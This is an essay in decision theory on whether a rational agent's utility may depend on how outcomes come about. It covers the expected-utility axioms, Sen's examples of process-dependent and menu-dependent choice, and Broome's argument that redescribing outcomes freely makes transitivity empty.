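# Preferences about how outcomes come about, and the case for outcome-only utility

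## What utility theory means by an outcome

Decision theory studies how an agent's preferences, beliefs and choices should fit together. Under its orthodox form, expected utility theory, an agent facing uncertainty should prefer the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This rule doesn't specify what an outcome includes, and in particular whether it includes how a result came about. People often care how a result came about, as when they want to win fairly, or to hear the truth even when a lie would do them no harm.

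Ana wants her neighbour's piano and can get it for £500 in two ways. She can bargain honestly, or she can invent a rival seller who would take that price. The neighbour would never learn of the lie, and either way Ana would end up with the piano and the neighbour with £500. If Ana prefers to bargain honestly, there are two questions about her preference. The first is whether reason permits it, given that the result is the same. The second is whether expected utility theory can represent it, or whether it makes Ana something other than a utility maximiser. The second question is mostly mathematical and mostly has an answer, but that answer doesn't settle the first. It is easy to confuse the two questions by moving from "a rational agent maximises utility" to "a rational agent cares only about results".

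### The axioms and the theorem

An agent prefers A to B when she finds A more desirable or more worth choosing, and she is indifferent when she finds each at least as desirable as the other. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) the prizes are holidays, for a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, so a 3/4 chance of Cardiff with a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam is a lottery. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, in work of 1944, placed four conditions on preferences over lotteries:

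1. Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. The traveller can rank Bangkok against Cardiff, and against any gamble on the other two cities.
2. Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A. With Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, Cardiff must be above Amsterdam.
3. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. Some chance of Cardiff, at the risk of Amsterdam, is just as good to her as Bangkok for certain.
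4. Independence: mixing two lotteries with a third, in equal proportion, does not change the preference between them. If she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, she also prefers a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam to a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam.

All four have critics. The philosopher Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, questions completeness with the example of someone who has lived in Germany all her life and has no preference between Nebraska and Wyoming. A well-known defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent with intransitive preferences would find acceptable one by one, but that leaves her with less than she could have kept. Continuity looks wrong to people who would not risk their life for $10 at any odds, though they would probably cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

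The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem then runs as follows. Start with a finite set of outcomes and an agent with preferences over all the lotteries on that set, including lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries. Her preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that she ranks lotteries by their expected utility:

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ)

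Here the O's are the lottery's possible outcomes and the p's are their probabilities. Only the zero and the unit of u are arbitrary, as with a temperature scale, so replacing u with a·u + b, for any positive a, leaves every ranking unchanged.

The numbers come from the agent's own trade-offs. Say we assign Amsterdam 0 and Cardiff 1. If the traveller finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then u(Bangkok) = 1/4 · 0 + 3/4 · 1 = 3/4. If we instead assigned Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would get 4.

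### Utility comes out of preference

Utility in this procedure is a summary of the traveller's preferences, not a measure of satisfaction she is trying to collect. Thoma calls this reading constructivist and points out that, if it is right, the instruction "maximise expected utility" adds nothing to the advice to have preferences that satisfy the axioms. An agent who satisfies the axioms already counts as a maximiser so long as she acts on her preferences, and one who violates them has no utility function whose expectation she could maximise.

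Realists about utility disagree, because they take it to be something psychological, usually strength of desire. For them the instruction does have content of its own, but they need an argument for it from outside the theorem. In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg point out that we can represent a bank's cash machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, even though it isn't one. Likewise, the fact that an agent's preferences fit an expected utility formula tells us little about how she actually decides or what she wants. Meacham and Weisberg also warn against trying to solve this problem by counting every impulse that moves a person as part of utility. Utility is then "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out", and the claim that people ought to maximise it becomes trivial.

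If Ana's preferences satisfy the axioms, her utilities already reflect her concern for honesty, so she loses no utility by acting on it, though she may lose money or some chance of getting the piano. A critic therefore can't object that she gives up utility by insisting on honesty, and has to show that the preference is defective in itself or that it conflicts with her other preferences.

### How much goes into an outcome

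The theorem starts with a set of outcomes but doesn't specify what those outcomes are or how finely to describe them. In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) argues that the same is true of standard decision theory in general, because it presupposes a description that already captures whatever is relevant to the agent and so cannot be used to judge whether that description is legitimate.

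The choice of what to list as an outcome limits which preferences Ana can have. If whoever sets up the problem lists "Ana has the piano, the neighbour has £500" as a single outcome, both versions of the purchase are the same item, and nobody can strictly prefer an item to itself. Ana's indifference then follows from the labels, before the axioms about risk are applied. The theorem applies just as well if the two purchases are listed as separate outcomes.

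Some made-up numbers show the difference. Let u be 0 for no piano and 1 for the piano honestly bought. Suppose Ana finds the piano bought with a lie exactly as good as a lottery with an 80% chance of the honest purchase and a 20% chance of no piano, so that u for the dishonest purchase is 0.8. Now let the lie be sure to work, while honest bargaining works 85% of the time. Honesty has an expected utility of 0.85 and the lie 0.8, so Ana bargains honestly. Her cousin Ben, who has one entry for both purchases, scores the lie at 1 and honesty at 0.85, and he lies. Both of them satisfy all four axioms and both maximise expected utility. (If honest bargaining worked only 75% of the time, Ana would lie too.)

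Utility theory can therefore represent such preferences, with two limits. One is that continuity requires Ana to accept a small enough risk of lying in exchange for a near-certain honest purchase. Ana does, but a stricter Ana would accept no such risk and would rather go without the piano than lie. She ranks "no piano" between "piano by a lie" and "piano honestly". Yet any lottery between those two with a positive chance of the lie is worse than no piano, and the lottery with no chance of it is better. No lottery is exactly as good as no piano, so her preferences violate the continuity axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that absolute prohibitions are the main obstacle to reconciling decision theory with ethical views on which more than consequences count. It also notes that such prohibitions are hard to apply under risk, since very many ordinary acts carry a tiny chance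 of killing an innocent person.

The other limit is that the theorem assumes a lottery over lotteries is equivalent to the simple lottery with the same overall odds. For example, a 50% chance of entering a draw that gives a 50% chance of Cardiff counts as a 25% chance of Cardiff. Someone who enjoys the suspense of two draws therefore has a preference about process that the formalism leaves out, unless the description of the prize includes the number of draws.

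Leonard Savage, one of the founders of utility theory, extended it in 1954 to cases where nobody supplies the probabilities. He called outcomes "consequences" and, by Thoma's account, wanted their description to cover "everything that might happen to the person". The philosopher James Joyce later turned this into a test, under which a description is not detailed enough if there is some circumstance whose presence would make the agent strictly prefer the outcome to the same outcome without it. "Ana has the piano" fails this test, and so does "I drink lemonade this weekend" if the agent likes lemonade better in hot weather, in which case the description has to include the weather.

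Joyce's rule allows an agent to care about how an outcome comes about. If the act makes a difference to her, it belongs in the description of the outcome. As Thoma points out, the rule implies that an agent's evaluation of an outcome should not depend on the act that brought it about. This is because the description already includes anything about the act that matters to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists lying among its examples of what a description may include, and adds that one can distinguish the agent's own lies from other people's. Richard Jeffrey, who built the main rival to Savage's theory, went further and defined outcomes so that each one entails the act and the state of the world that produced it. On his definition, two different acts never share an outcome.

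Much applied work describes outcomes in far less detail. Utility theory grew out of gambling problems, where Pascal assumed that the thing to maximise was money, and many of the standard puzzles still have sums of money as prizes. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, define lotteries in the usual way, as probability measures over "the final outcomes", and their main example of a choice under risk has prizes in French francs. In the theory of lotteries, "final" need only mean that no further lottery follows, so the description of a prize can still include its history.

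There are decent reasons for thin descriptions. Nobody can solve a decision problem that lists every circumstance they might care about. And if any difference at all may split one outcome into two, the axioms may rule out nothing, a difficulty that the philosopher John Broome pressed in 1991. Joyce thinks a simplified model is fine to the extent that the agent has good reason to think the full one would give the same answer. A model containing only pianos and pounds suits Ben, but it gives the wrong answer for Ana at 85%.

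### Final outcomes, comprehensive outcomes and trajectories

The piano case, as a tree:

```
          +-- bargains honestly ------> Ana: piano   neighbour: £500
          |
Ana ------+-- invents a rival offer --> Ana: piano   neighbour: £500
          |
          +-- makes no offer ---------> Ana: £500    neighbour: piano
```

The final outcome, which the economist Amartya Sen calls the "culmination outcome", is the state of affairs at the end of a branch, regardless of how it came about. The upper two branches have the same final outcome. Sen's "comprehensive outcome" adds the process that led to the final outcome, including who chose and from which options, so it differs across all three branches. The available options matter to someone like Sen's polite guest, who never takes the largest slice on the plate and so has to know what else is on it.

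A trajectory, also called a history, is a complete sequence of states and actions, here a whole path through the tree from left to right. It carries the same information as a comprehensive outcome, provided its states record who is acting and which options are open.

A utility function U is outcome-only if it gives the same value to any two trajectories with the same final outcome. That is, U(t) = U(t′) whenever end(t) = end(t′), where end(t) is the state in which trajectory t ends. Ben's function is outcome-only, but Ana's isn't. Every outcome-only function is also a function on trajectories, and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem applies to lotteries over trajectories as well as to lotteries over end states. Anyone who claims that a rational agent must have outcome-only utility is therefore adding a condition to the four axioms, and that condition needs its own defence.

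It also matters why Ana dislikes the lie. She might fear that the neighbour will find out and tell the street, that guilt will spoil her playing, or that one lie will make the next one easier. An agent with outcome-only utility can take all of these effects into account, because a damaged reputation or a bad conscience is part of how things stand at the end. Once such an effect is included in the tree, the upper two branches no longer finish in the same state. Nobody in this dispute objects to this instrumental concern for process. They disagree about the preference that remains without the effects. Even if the neighbour were going to move abroad, Ana were going to forget the conversation and no habit would form, she would still prefer, beforehand, to get the piano honestly. In Savage's scheme acts are objects of instrumental desire only, so an intrinsic concern for honesty has to be included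 in the outcome or left out of the model.

We can reasonably doubt how many people have such preferences. Someone who tries to picture a lie with no consequences may still be reacting to the consequences that lies usually have. We can't learn much from ordinary behaviour either, because an Ana who fears discovery and an Ana who objects to lying as such will act alike unless someone can guarantee that the lie won't be discovered.

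## Sen's case for preferences that include the choice process

Behaviour alone doesn't show whether Ana objects to lying or only fears discovery, yet some economists in the mid-twentieth century tried to build a theory of choice that left motives out. As Baccelli recounts in *Le comportement et le concept de choix* (2013), Paul Samuelson wanted in 1938 a theory of behaviour with no trace of the concept of utility, and in 1949 I. M. D. Little hoped to explain behaviour by behaviour alone. Their approach, known as revealed preference, starts from a choice function C, where C(S) is the set of options the agent would be willing to pick from a menu S. If her choices from different menus are consistent in the right way, we can describe her as maximising some preference without asking what she wants. Many economists came to treat this consistency as what makes choices rational.

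Amartya Sen, who had worked on the mathematics of choice functions himself, accepted the theorems but objected to this use of them. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, called the idea of internal consistency "essentially confused", because nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. His case depends mostly on a few small social situations in which sensible people break the weakest of the standard conditions.

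### The guest and the cake

The condition is called property alpha, or contraction consistency. If an agent would pick an option from a large menu, and that option is still there when the menu shrinks, she should still be willing to pick it. In symbols:

If S ⊆ T, a ∈ C(T) and a ∈ S, then a ∈ C(S).

Someone who chooses the apple when offered an apple, a pear and an orange should also choose it when offered only the apple and the pear. This is hard to dispute, since removing the orange doesn't make the apple worse than the pear.

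Now take three slices of cake, x, y and z, in rising order of size. A guest wants as much cake as he can get, but he thinks it rude to take the largest slice on the plate. From x, y and z he takes y. If somebody else has already had z when the plate reaches him, y is the largest slice left, so he takes x. Written out:

C({x, y, z}) = {y}, but C({x, y}) = {x}.

The guest picks y from the larger menu, and y is still on the smaller one. Alpha therefore requires y to be among his choices from the smaller menu, but he doesn't choose it.

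No fixed ranking of the slices can produce these choices. If he picks y from all three because he ranks nothing above it, then he doesn't rank x above y, and y should remain acceptable when only x and y are left. This holds even if his ranking is incomplete. Ana's concern for honesty was easier to accommodate because adding "by a lie" to one of the entries was enough, whereas the guest's attitude to slice y depends on a slice he doesn't take.

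Still, his choice is hard to fault. He has a clear aim, he knows which slice he would take from any plate, and no other available slice would have served him better by his own standards.

*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) gives an example of the same pattern in which a diner chooses apple pie over brownies, but switches to brownies on hearing that there is also crème caramel. We would probably doubt his rationality, at least until he explained himself. His choice function has the same form as the polite guest's, so whatever makes one of them reasonable and the other odd must lie outside the choice function.

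### Why choices cannot contradict each other

Sen explained this by comparing choices with statements. "x is better than y" and "y is better than x" contradict each other, but picking x from one plate and y from another are acts, which don't contradict each other the way statements do. We get a contradiction only if we read each choice as an assertion that the chosen slice is better than the rejected ones. That reading fits someone who only wants cake, but not the guest, who passes over y on one plate because of how taking it would look or what it would amount to, not because he finds the slice itself worse.

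Passing the test doesn't prove much either. Someone who always took what she wanted least would satisfy alpha, since the worst item on a large menu is also the worst item on any smaller menu that contains it. We could tell that something had gone wrong only if we knew what she wanted.

Baccelli separates two claims that Sen tends to run together. The negative claim is that every formal condition on choices has some reasonable exception. The positive claim is that a condition binds an agent only given some assumption about her preferences. One could accept the positive claim and reject the negative one, for instance by holding that for some preferences, alpha has no exceptions. Baccelli roughly takes this position. He doubts that Sen's examples establish the negative claim, but he thinks that identifying their flaws strengthens the positive one.

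### Information from the menu

Two of those examples differ from the cake in ways that matter here. In one, a woman accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea when her only other option is to stay away. If the acquaintance had also offered cocaine, she might well have stayed away. This breaks alpha in the same way as the cake, with tea as x, staying away as y and cocaine as z. The example descends from one that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described in 1957. A diner avoids the steak in an unfamiliar restaurant but orders it once he hears that the kitchen also serves frogs' legs, which he takes as a sign of a good cook.

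Sen calls this the epistemic value of the menu. The guest changes her mind about tea because of what she learns about her host from the offer of cocaine. She can do so without caring about process. Suppose she values tea in good company at 1, staying at home at 0.6, and tea with a drug user at 0. If she initially thinks there is a 5% chance that her host uses drugs, tea has an expected utility of 0.95 and she goes. Once he offers her cocaine, she is nearly certain that he does, so the expected utility of tea falls to about 0 and she stays at home. Her utilities depend only on outcomes and stay the same throughout. The tea case is therefore good evidence against alpha as a universal test of rationality, but it is not evidence that agents should care how outcomes come about.

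Baccelli objects that the case works only if the menus come in a certain order. If the guest first gets the offer that includes cocaine and later a plain invitation to tea, she will decline both times, because she already knows that the host uses cocaine. In that order, her choices violate no condition. The standard theory defines C on a set of menus with no order among them, so Baccelli thinks order effects like this fall outside it.

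Sen's defenders could answer that C lists what the guest would do if she faced each menu, rather than recording successive choices. On that reading, a guest who gets only the plain invitation never hears about the cocaine, and her choices still violate alpha. Anyone who wants to keep alpha then has to restrict it to agents whose beliefs about the options don't vary with the menu. We can't check that restriction by looking at choices alone, so accepting it already grants most of what Sen wanted.

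### Refusing something one could have had

The other example is fasting. A man who could eat well chooses to eat nothing. When the only food available would leave him half-starved anyway, he eats it, because going without would no longer be much of a fast. Sen connects the case with a freedom to reject, because the man can turn down a good meal only if he has one available.

Sen gives a related example about newspapers under an authoritarian government. A liberal reader who can get the official paper, a dissident paper or no paper might pick the official one. If the government bans the dissident paper, the official paper still has the same articles, but she reads nothing because she doesn't want the government to choose for her.

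Baccelli suggests that the fasting man's underlying preference is about which menu he has. Given a choice between plenty of food and very little, he would choose plenty and then fast. His choices among menus satisfy alpha, and the puzzle about the food seems to go away. This describes his motive well, but someone who can't choose the menu, such as a prisoner on short rations, will still violate alpha in his food choices if he has this attitude to fasting. The fasting man also seems to want something that outcome-only utility leaves out, since he could end up equally hungry on a day with plenty of food and a day with little, and still count only the first as a fast.

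### Who does the choosing

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen shifted his focus from the menu of options to who chooses from it. In his example, you arrive at a garden party and see which chair is the most comfortable. You would be delighted if the host insisted that you sit there, but if the choice is left to you, you sit somewhere less comfortable.

An observer who looks only at where people sit would find this confusing. In the first case you are glad to be in the best chair, and in the second you could be in it and decline. The available chairs are the same in both cases, so the menu can't explain the difference. What differs is who assigns the chair, and your ranking is something like this:

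1. The host gives you the best chair.
2. You choose an ordinary chair.
3. You choose the best chair for yourself.

The first and third items have the same final outcome but different comprehensive outcomes, because a different person does the choosing. Sen calls your preference here chooser-dependent and the cake guest's menu-dependent, since the guest's preference between two slices changes with what else is on offer. Sen allows for both by letting a person's ranking of x against y depend on the menu S and the chooser j.

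Sen also lists several reasons why someone might have a chooser-dependent preference. She might worry about her reputation, feel bound by a moral or social commitment, enjoy one process more than another, or follow a convention without much thought. Someone who leaves the best chair alone so that people will invite her again cares about the process only instrumentally. Sen's larger claim concerns someone who would still leave the chair alone at a party full of strangers she will never meet again.

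### Maximising over comprehensive outcomes

Sen still held on to maximisation. He argued that the person who takes the ordinary chair may well be maximising if we define her preferences over comprehensive outcomes. Our mistake was to list her options as chairs, without including how she would come to have them. She picks the best of the options open to her, which don't include being given the best chair by the host.

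Sen uses "maximisation" in a weaker sense than much of economics does. He distinguishes an option that is best, meaning at least as good as every alternative, from one that is maximal, meaning only that no alternative is better. An option can be maximal without being best when an agent can't rank some of her options. Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better, has no best option, but both haystacks are maximal, so a maximising donkey would eat one of them. Sen therefore asks for less than the four axioms of expected utility theory, because he doesn't assume completeness. But he says little about risk, and these examples don't show how the guest should rank lotteries over cake.

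Another natural description of the cake guest is that he always prefers larger slices but follows a rule against taking the largest. Sen formalised this as a self-imposed constraint. The agent first restricts the menu S to a permitted subset K(S), then picks an option from K(S) that is maximal under a fixed ranking R. For the guest, K removes the largest slice and R ranks slices by size.

Sen shows that for any constraint and fixed ranking R, some menu-dependent preference gives the same choices, provided the constraint always permits at least one option. For each menu, this preference keeps the ranking R among the permitted options and places them all above every forbidden one. A forbidden option is then never maximal, because a permitted one ranks above it, and the maximal options are the ones the agent would have picked under the constraint. For the guest, this gives y over x over z when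 all three slices are available, and x over y when only those two are.

Sen called the result an "as if" preference and didn't think the equivalence showed that constraints are really preferences. Someone following a rule against taking the larger slice may still want it. This matters if we want to know what would be good for him, or how he would respond if someone released him from the rule, but not if we only want to predict which slice he takes.

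Two polite guests could choose differently, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the slices of cake have sizes 1, 2 and 3. The first guest never takes the largest slice. The second dislikes taking it as much as losing 1.5 units of cake, so slice 3 is worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 to him when it is the largest.

| Slices on the plate | Guest with a strict rule takes | Guest with a cost of 1.5 takes |
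|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 3 | 1 | 3 |

Both guests break alpha on the first two plates and differ only on the last, where being polite means giving up two units of cake. If we raise the second guest's penalty for taking the largest slice above 2, he chooses the same as the first on every plate. This is a small example of Sen's equivalence, which covers only choices without risk. With any finite penalty, the second guest will accept a small enough chance of ending up with the largest slice in return for a better chance of a good one. A guest whose rule forbids even that risk has the same problem with continuity as the strict version of Ana.

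Later economists fitted the idea of a constraint into the standard theory. In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) respond to the widespread view, which they trace to Sen's 1993 paper, that the usual approach can't handle external norms. They model a norm as a list of forbidden pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option that one may not take from it. A choice function is rationalisable, given the norm, if some ranking makes the chosen options the best of those the norm allows. If the norm forbids taking the largest slice on any plate, the guest's choices fit a ranking by size. The norm is an input to the model, so whoever applies it must identify the norm independently of the choices. Otherwise they could forbid everything the agent didn't choose and rationalise any behaviour.

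The political scientist Keith Dowding reached a similar position earlier, in *Revealed Preference and External Reference* (2002). He agrees that we have to look beyond the choice function to a person's motives before we can call her inconsistent, but denies that this puts Sen at odds with standard theory. The disagreement is smaller than the papers' titles might suggest, because Sen's target was the claim that conditions like alpha are requirements of reason by themselves. Someone who first assumes that shoppers care only about the goods, and then uses alpha as a working assumption about them, has supplied the outside reference that Sen asked for.

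Martin Sandbu's *Valuing Processes* (2007) develops the constructive part of Sen's proposal, that people can value the process itself. One simple way to write down such preferences is to rank pairs, each made up of a process and a final outcome. We can't always score the two parts separately and add the results. At the garden party, being assigned a chair by the host may be pleasant if it is the best chair and humiliating if it is the broken one, so the value of the process depends on the outcome. In other cases adding works well enough, as it did for the second cake guest, whose discomfort at taking the largest slice was always worth 1.5 units.

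### Is politeness part of the final outcome?

A defender of outcome-only utility might accept everything so far and still see no need for Sen's distinction, because politeness can be counted as part of the outcome. An evening that ends with the guest having behaved well then has a different final outcome from one that ends with the guest having behaved badly, and the guest prefers the first.

Part of this is right, since an offended host or an embarrassed guest would make the evenings end differently. As with Ana's lie, we should remove those effects. Suppose that on the first evening all three slices are on the plate when our guest takes y, and a second guest then takes z. On the other evening, the second guest takes z first, and our guest then takes y. Nobody else notices or minds, and by the next morning both guests have forgotten the order. Either way, our guest has eaten y, the second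 guest has eaten z, and x is left on the plate. By our guest's own standard, he behaved properly on the first evening and rudely on the second, when y was the largest slice available to him. He can care about that difference even though the cake, the plate and everyone's minds end up in the same state on both evenings.

The defender can reply that, at the end of the second evening, it is still true that our guest took the largest slice, and that the final outcome can include this fact. Sen's texts suggest that he would accept this richer description but point out that it is his own, since a final outcome that includes who took what, and from which options, is a comprehensive outcome. If we can add any fact about the past to the end state, no two different histories share a final outcome. A requirement to value equal final outcomes equally then rules out no preferences, so the defender can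 still say that "only outcomes matter" but has given up the restriction that was in dispute.

Sen (2000), in *Consequential Evaluation and Practical Reason*, applied the same idea to a much graver case, from the Indian epic the *Mahabharata*. The warrior Arjuna hesitates before a great battle because of the killing it will involve, and Krishna, his charioteer and adviser, tells him to do his duty whatever the consequences. Sen thinks Arjuna is right to consider the consequences, but that a count of the dead would leave out much of what troubles him. Arjuna would do some of the killing himself, and some of the dead would be people he loves. Sen includes both facts in the outcome that Arjuna has to evaluate, and he holds that a person deciding what to do shouldn't ignore her own position in what happens. Sen is therefore a consequentialist if the term covers judging acts by their comprehensive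 outcomes, but not if it is limited to final outcomes.

Sen's answer to the objection leaves a difficulty. The man who switched from apple pie to brownies could say that he values brownies more when crème caramel is available, and this too is a fact about the process. Sen would ask him what aim or norm makes the crème caramel relevant, a question the polite guest can answer well. But Sen gives no general rule for deciding which answers are good enough, and without one, as Broome argued, the axioms may forbid nothing.

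## Broome's argument that outcomes cannot be described at will

Broome developed this worry with the example of Maurice, who is choosing how to spend a holiday. Maurice chooses staying at home over visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him, and Rome over mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he chooses mountaineering over staying at home because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay. He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over mountaineering, since visiting Rome is cultured.

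Maurice's preferences are cyclic. He prefers home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home, which violates transitivity. Yet he has a reason for each choice, and it is hard to say what he has got wrong. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, points out that such cases are easy to construct, because they require only a consideration, like cowardice here, that applies when the agent compares some pairs of options but not others.

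The usual defence of transitivity is that Maurice really has four options rather than three. Write H(R) for staying at home when Rome was the alternative, and H(M) for staying at home when mountaineering was the alternative. Only H(M) involves cowardice. From best to worst, Maurice's ranking is then:

H(R), Rome, mountaineering, H(M)

Treating the two ways of staying at home as different outcomes removes the circle from Maurice's preferences. We did much the same for Ana by adding "by a lie" to one of her outcomes, and we could do it for Sen's polite guest by noting which slice was the largest on the plate. Separating the two ways of staying at home also seems fair to Maurice, since he does think of them as different.

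### Why free redescription empties transitivity

But this defence works for anybody. Suppose there are n options and the agent chooses between two at a time, so there are n(n − 1)/2 possible choices. Now split every option according to what the agent would be turning down, and write a(b) for "a when b was the alternative". Each of the n options has n − 1 alternatives, so there are n(n − 1) items. A choice between a and b is now a choice between a(b) and b(a), and neither item can occur in any other choice.

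Under transitivity, if the agent takes x over y and y over z, she must not take z over x. A violation requires an item, such as y, that occurs in two different choices. After the split no item does, so no set of choices can violate transitivity.

We can construct a ranking that fits the agent's choices by giving every item she takes a utility of 1 and every item she leaves a utility of 0. If she would be happy with either, both get 1. This ranking is complete and transitive, and it produces exactly the choices she made, whatever they were.

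For Maurice n is 3, which gives six items and three choices:

| Choice | Maurice takes | Maurice leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | H(R) | R(H) |
| Rome or mountaineering | R(M) | M(R) |
| Mountaineering or home | M(H) | H(M) |

No item appears twice. If Maurice reversed one or all of his choices, the items would only change columns, and the ranking with 1s and 0s would still work.

Before the split, transitivity is quite a strong condition. Leaving ties aside, there are 2³ = 8 ways to make the three holiday choices, and transitivity rules out the two that run in a circle. With ten options there are 45 choices and about 35 trillion ways to make them, of which transitivity permits about 3.6 million, or roughly one in ten million. After the split it permits all of them. (The same construction works for any way of acting over time, if utility can attach to whole histories.)

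Alpha, the condition that Sen's guest violated, becomes empty in the same way if we label each slice with the whole plate it came from. "Slice y from a plate of three" is not an option on the plate of two, so alpha does not constrain the guest's choices across the two plates. Baccelli and Mongin object that this saves the condition too easily. They would like the repaired condition, together with the guest's other preferences, to imply his polite choice, but it only permits that choice.

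The redescription that excuses Maurice also excuses less sympathetic people, as an example from Filipović shows. An investor called Herb is choosing between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen, and his only objective is a higher return. He hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, but likes it when the alternative is Renault. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. Splitting "Fiat" into "Fiat when Renault was the alternative" and "Fiat when Volkswagen was the alternative" removes the circle in his preferences, just as it did for Maurice. If rationality is only consistency, and everyone like Herb counts as consistent, then a theory of rational preference has no content.

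### Two ways to limit the splitting

Broome offered two remedies in *Weighing Goods* (1991). The first is a principle of individuation, under which two outcomes count as distinct only when they differ in a way that "makes it rational to have a preference between them". He calls such a difference a justifier. The second is a rational requirement of indifference. It lets us split outcomes as finely as we like, but an agent must be indifferent between two outcomes if no justifier distinguishes them.

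Both remedies give the same verdict on Maurice. Suppose first that his worry about cowardice is not a justifier. By the principle of individuation, H(R) and H(M) are then a single outcome, "home", and his preferences run in a circle again. By the requirement of indifference they remain two outcomes, but they must have the same utility. His choices imply

u(H(R)) > u(Rome) > u(mountaineering) > u(H(M)),

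which is impossible if the first and last numbers are equal. Either way, he is irrational. If cowardice is a justifier, on the other hand, H(R) and H(M) are different outcomes, he may prefer one to the other, and he has done nothing wrong.

The remedies differ in where the judgement about Maurice appears. The principle of individuation puts it into the list of outcomes, where a reader might mistake it for a neutral modelling choice. The requirement of indifference at least lets us state the preference we are calling irrational. It amounts to a constraint on the utility function, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds such constraints more promising in general than changes to the expected utility rule.

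Broome's remedies allow a preference about how an outcome came about only if it has a justification. Ana's preference for honest bargaining is allowed if the lie makes it rational to prefer one purchase to the other. Ben's indifference to the lie can also be allowed, because a justifier permits a preference but doesn't require one. A third buyer, Carl, prefers deals closed with a left-handed handshake and has no further reason for this. Under the principle of individuation, the left-handed and right-handed deals are the same outcome, so he has nothing to choose between. Under the requirement of indifference, they are two outcomes, and he ought not to care which he gets.

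Reaching outcome-only utility by this route would require an argument that nothing about how a final outcome comes about is ever a justifier, so that Ana's concern for honesty is no better than Carl's concern for handshakes. That is a claim about what matters, and transitivity and the other axioms do not support it.

Broome's account of justifiers comes from his larger project. In *The Coherence of Good* (1991), a chapter of *Weighing Goods*, he argues that betterness, both for individuals and in general, conforms to the axioms of expected utility theory. A justifier is then a difference that can affect how good an outcome is. By Filipović's account, Maurice has a justifier if staying at home after turning down the mountains really is cowardly, because that makes it a worse way to spend the holiday. A rejected alternative doesn't provide a justifier if it only brings different considerations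 to mind without changing how good the outcome is.

### The case against the moderate Humean

Broome used the emptiness problem against a popular view of practical reason. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he defines a Humean, after David Hume, as someone who believes that no individual preference can be irrational. On this view, it isn't irrational to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of your little finger. An extreme Humean accepts no rational limits on preferences at all. A moderate Humean believes that some patterns of preference are irrational, even though each preference in them would be acceptable by itself. Many decision theorists see their subject in roughly this way, since the axioms only restrict which preferences you can rationally combine.

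Broome argues that one can't hold both parts of the moderate view. To stop the splitting, we have to say that Maurice is not permitted to prefer H(R) to H(M), or Carl the left-handed deal to the right-handed one, unless something justifies the preference. But a Humean has ruled out such judgments about single preferences. If she insists that any preference is permitted, then every difference between outcomes is a justifier, every split is allowed, and transitivity no longer constrains choice. Broome concludes, in a passage Mamou quotes, that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

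A moderate Humean requires preferences to be consistent, and she also thinks that preferences about means should follow preferences about ends. As Broome states this second condition, it is irrational to prefer B to A if you prefer the result of A and have no intrinsic preference between A and B themselves. The exception for intrinsic preferences allows for people like Ana, who care about the act as well as its result. But it also lets anyone who picks a worse means excuse the choice by claiming to like that means for its own sake. So if the consistency requirement fails, the Humean can't easily rely on the condition about means and ends instead.

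Broome is right that both remedies forbid particular preferences. Humeans have therefore looked for another way to limit the splitting of outcomes, or denied that they need one.

### Preferences over choices that nobody could face

James Dreier, who says in *Rational preference* (1996) that Humeanism has "very strong attractions", looked for the limit in the agent's other preferences. Some preferences are practical, meaning that the agent could in principle act on them. Maurice can choose between H(R) and R(H), because that is the choice between home and Rome. But he can never choose between H(R) and mountaineering, because if mountaineering is the alternative to home, staying at home is H(M). His preference between H(R) and mountaineering is therefore non-practical. He can still form one by imagining a holiday at home when mountaineering is not on offer, and asking whether he would prefer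 it to a climb.

Maurice's six items make 15 pairs, of which three are practical. The proof of emptiness concerns only those three, and transitivity still constrains the other twelve. Since Maurice ranks H(R) above Rome and Rome above mountaineering, he must rank H(R) above mountaineering. If he says he would rather be on a mountain than at home even when staying home would not be cowardly, his preferences are intransitive, and splitting "home" does not remove the intransitivity.

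Dreier is right that this makes transitivity a real condition on preferences. The proof establishes that for any set of choices, some transitive ranking would produce them, but not that the agent has that ranking. Someone who had never noticed that his choices formed a cycle, or had noticed and didn't care what he was turning down, would be irrational on Dreier's view even if his choices matched Maurice's exactly. Dreier makes the same point against justifiers, arguing that a good reason an agent could have had doesn't make him rational if he was acting on something else.

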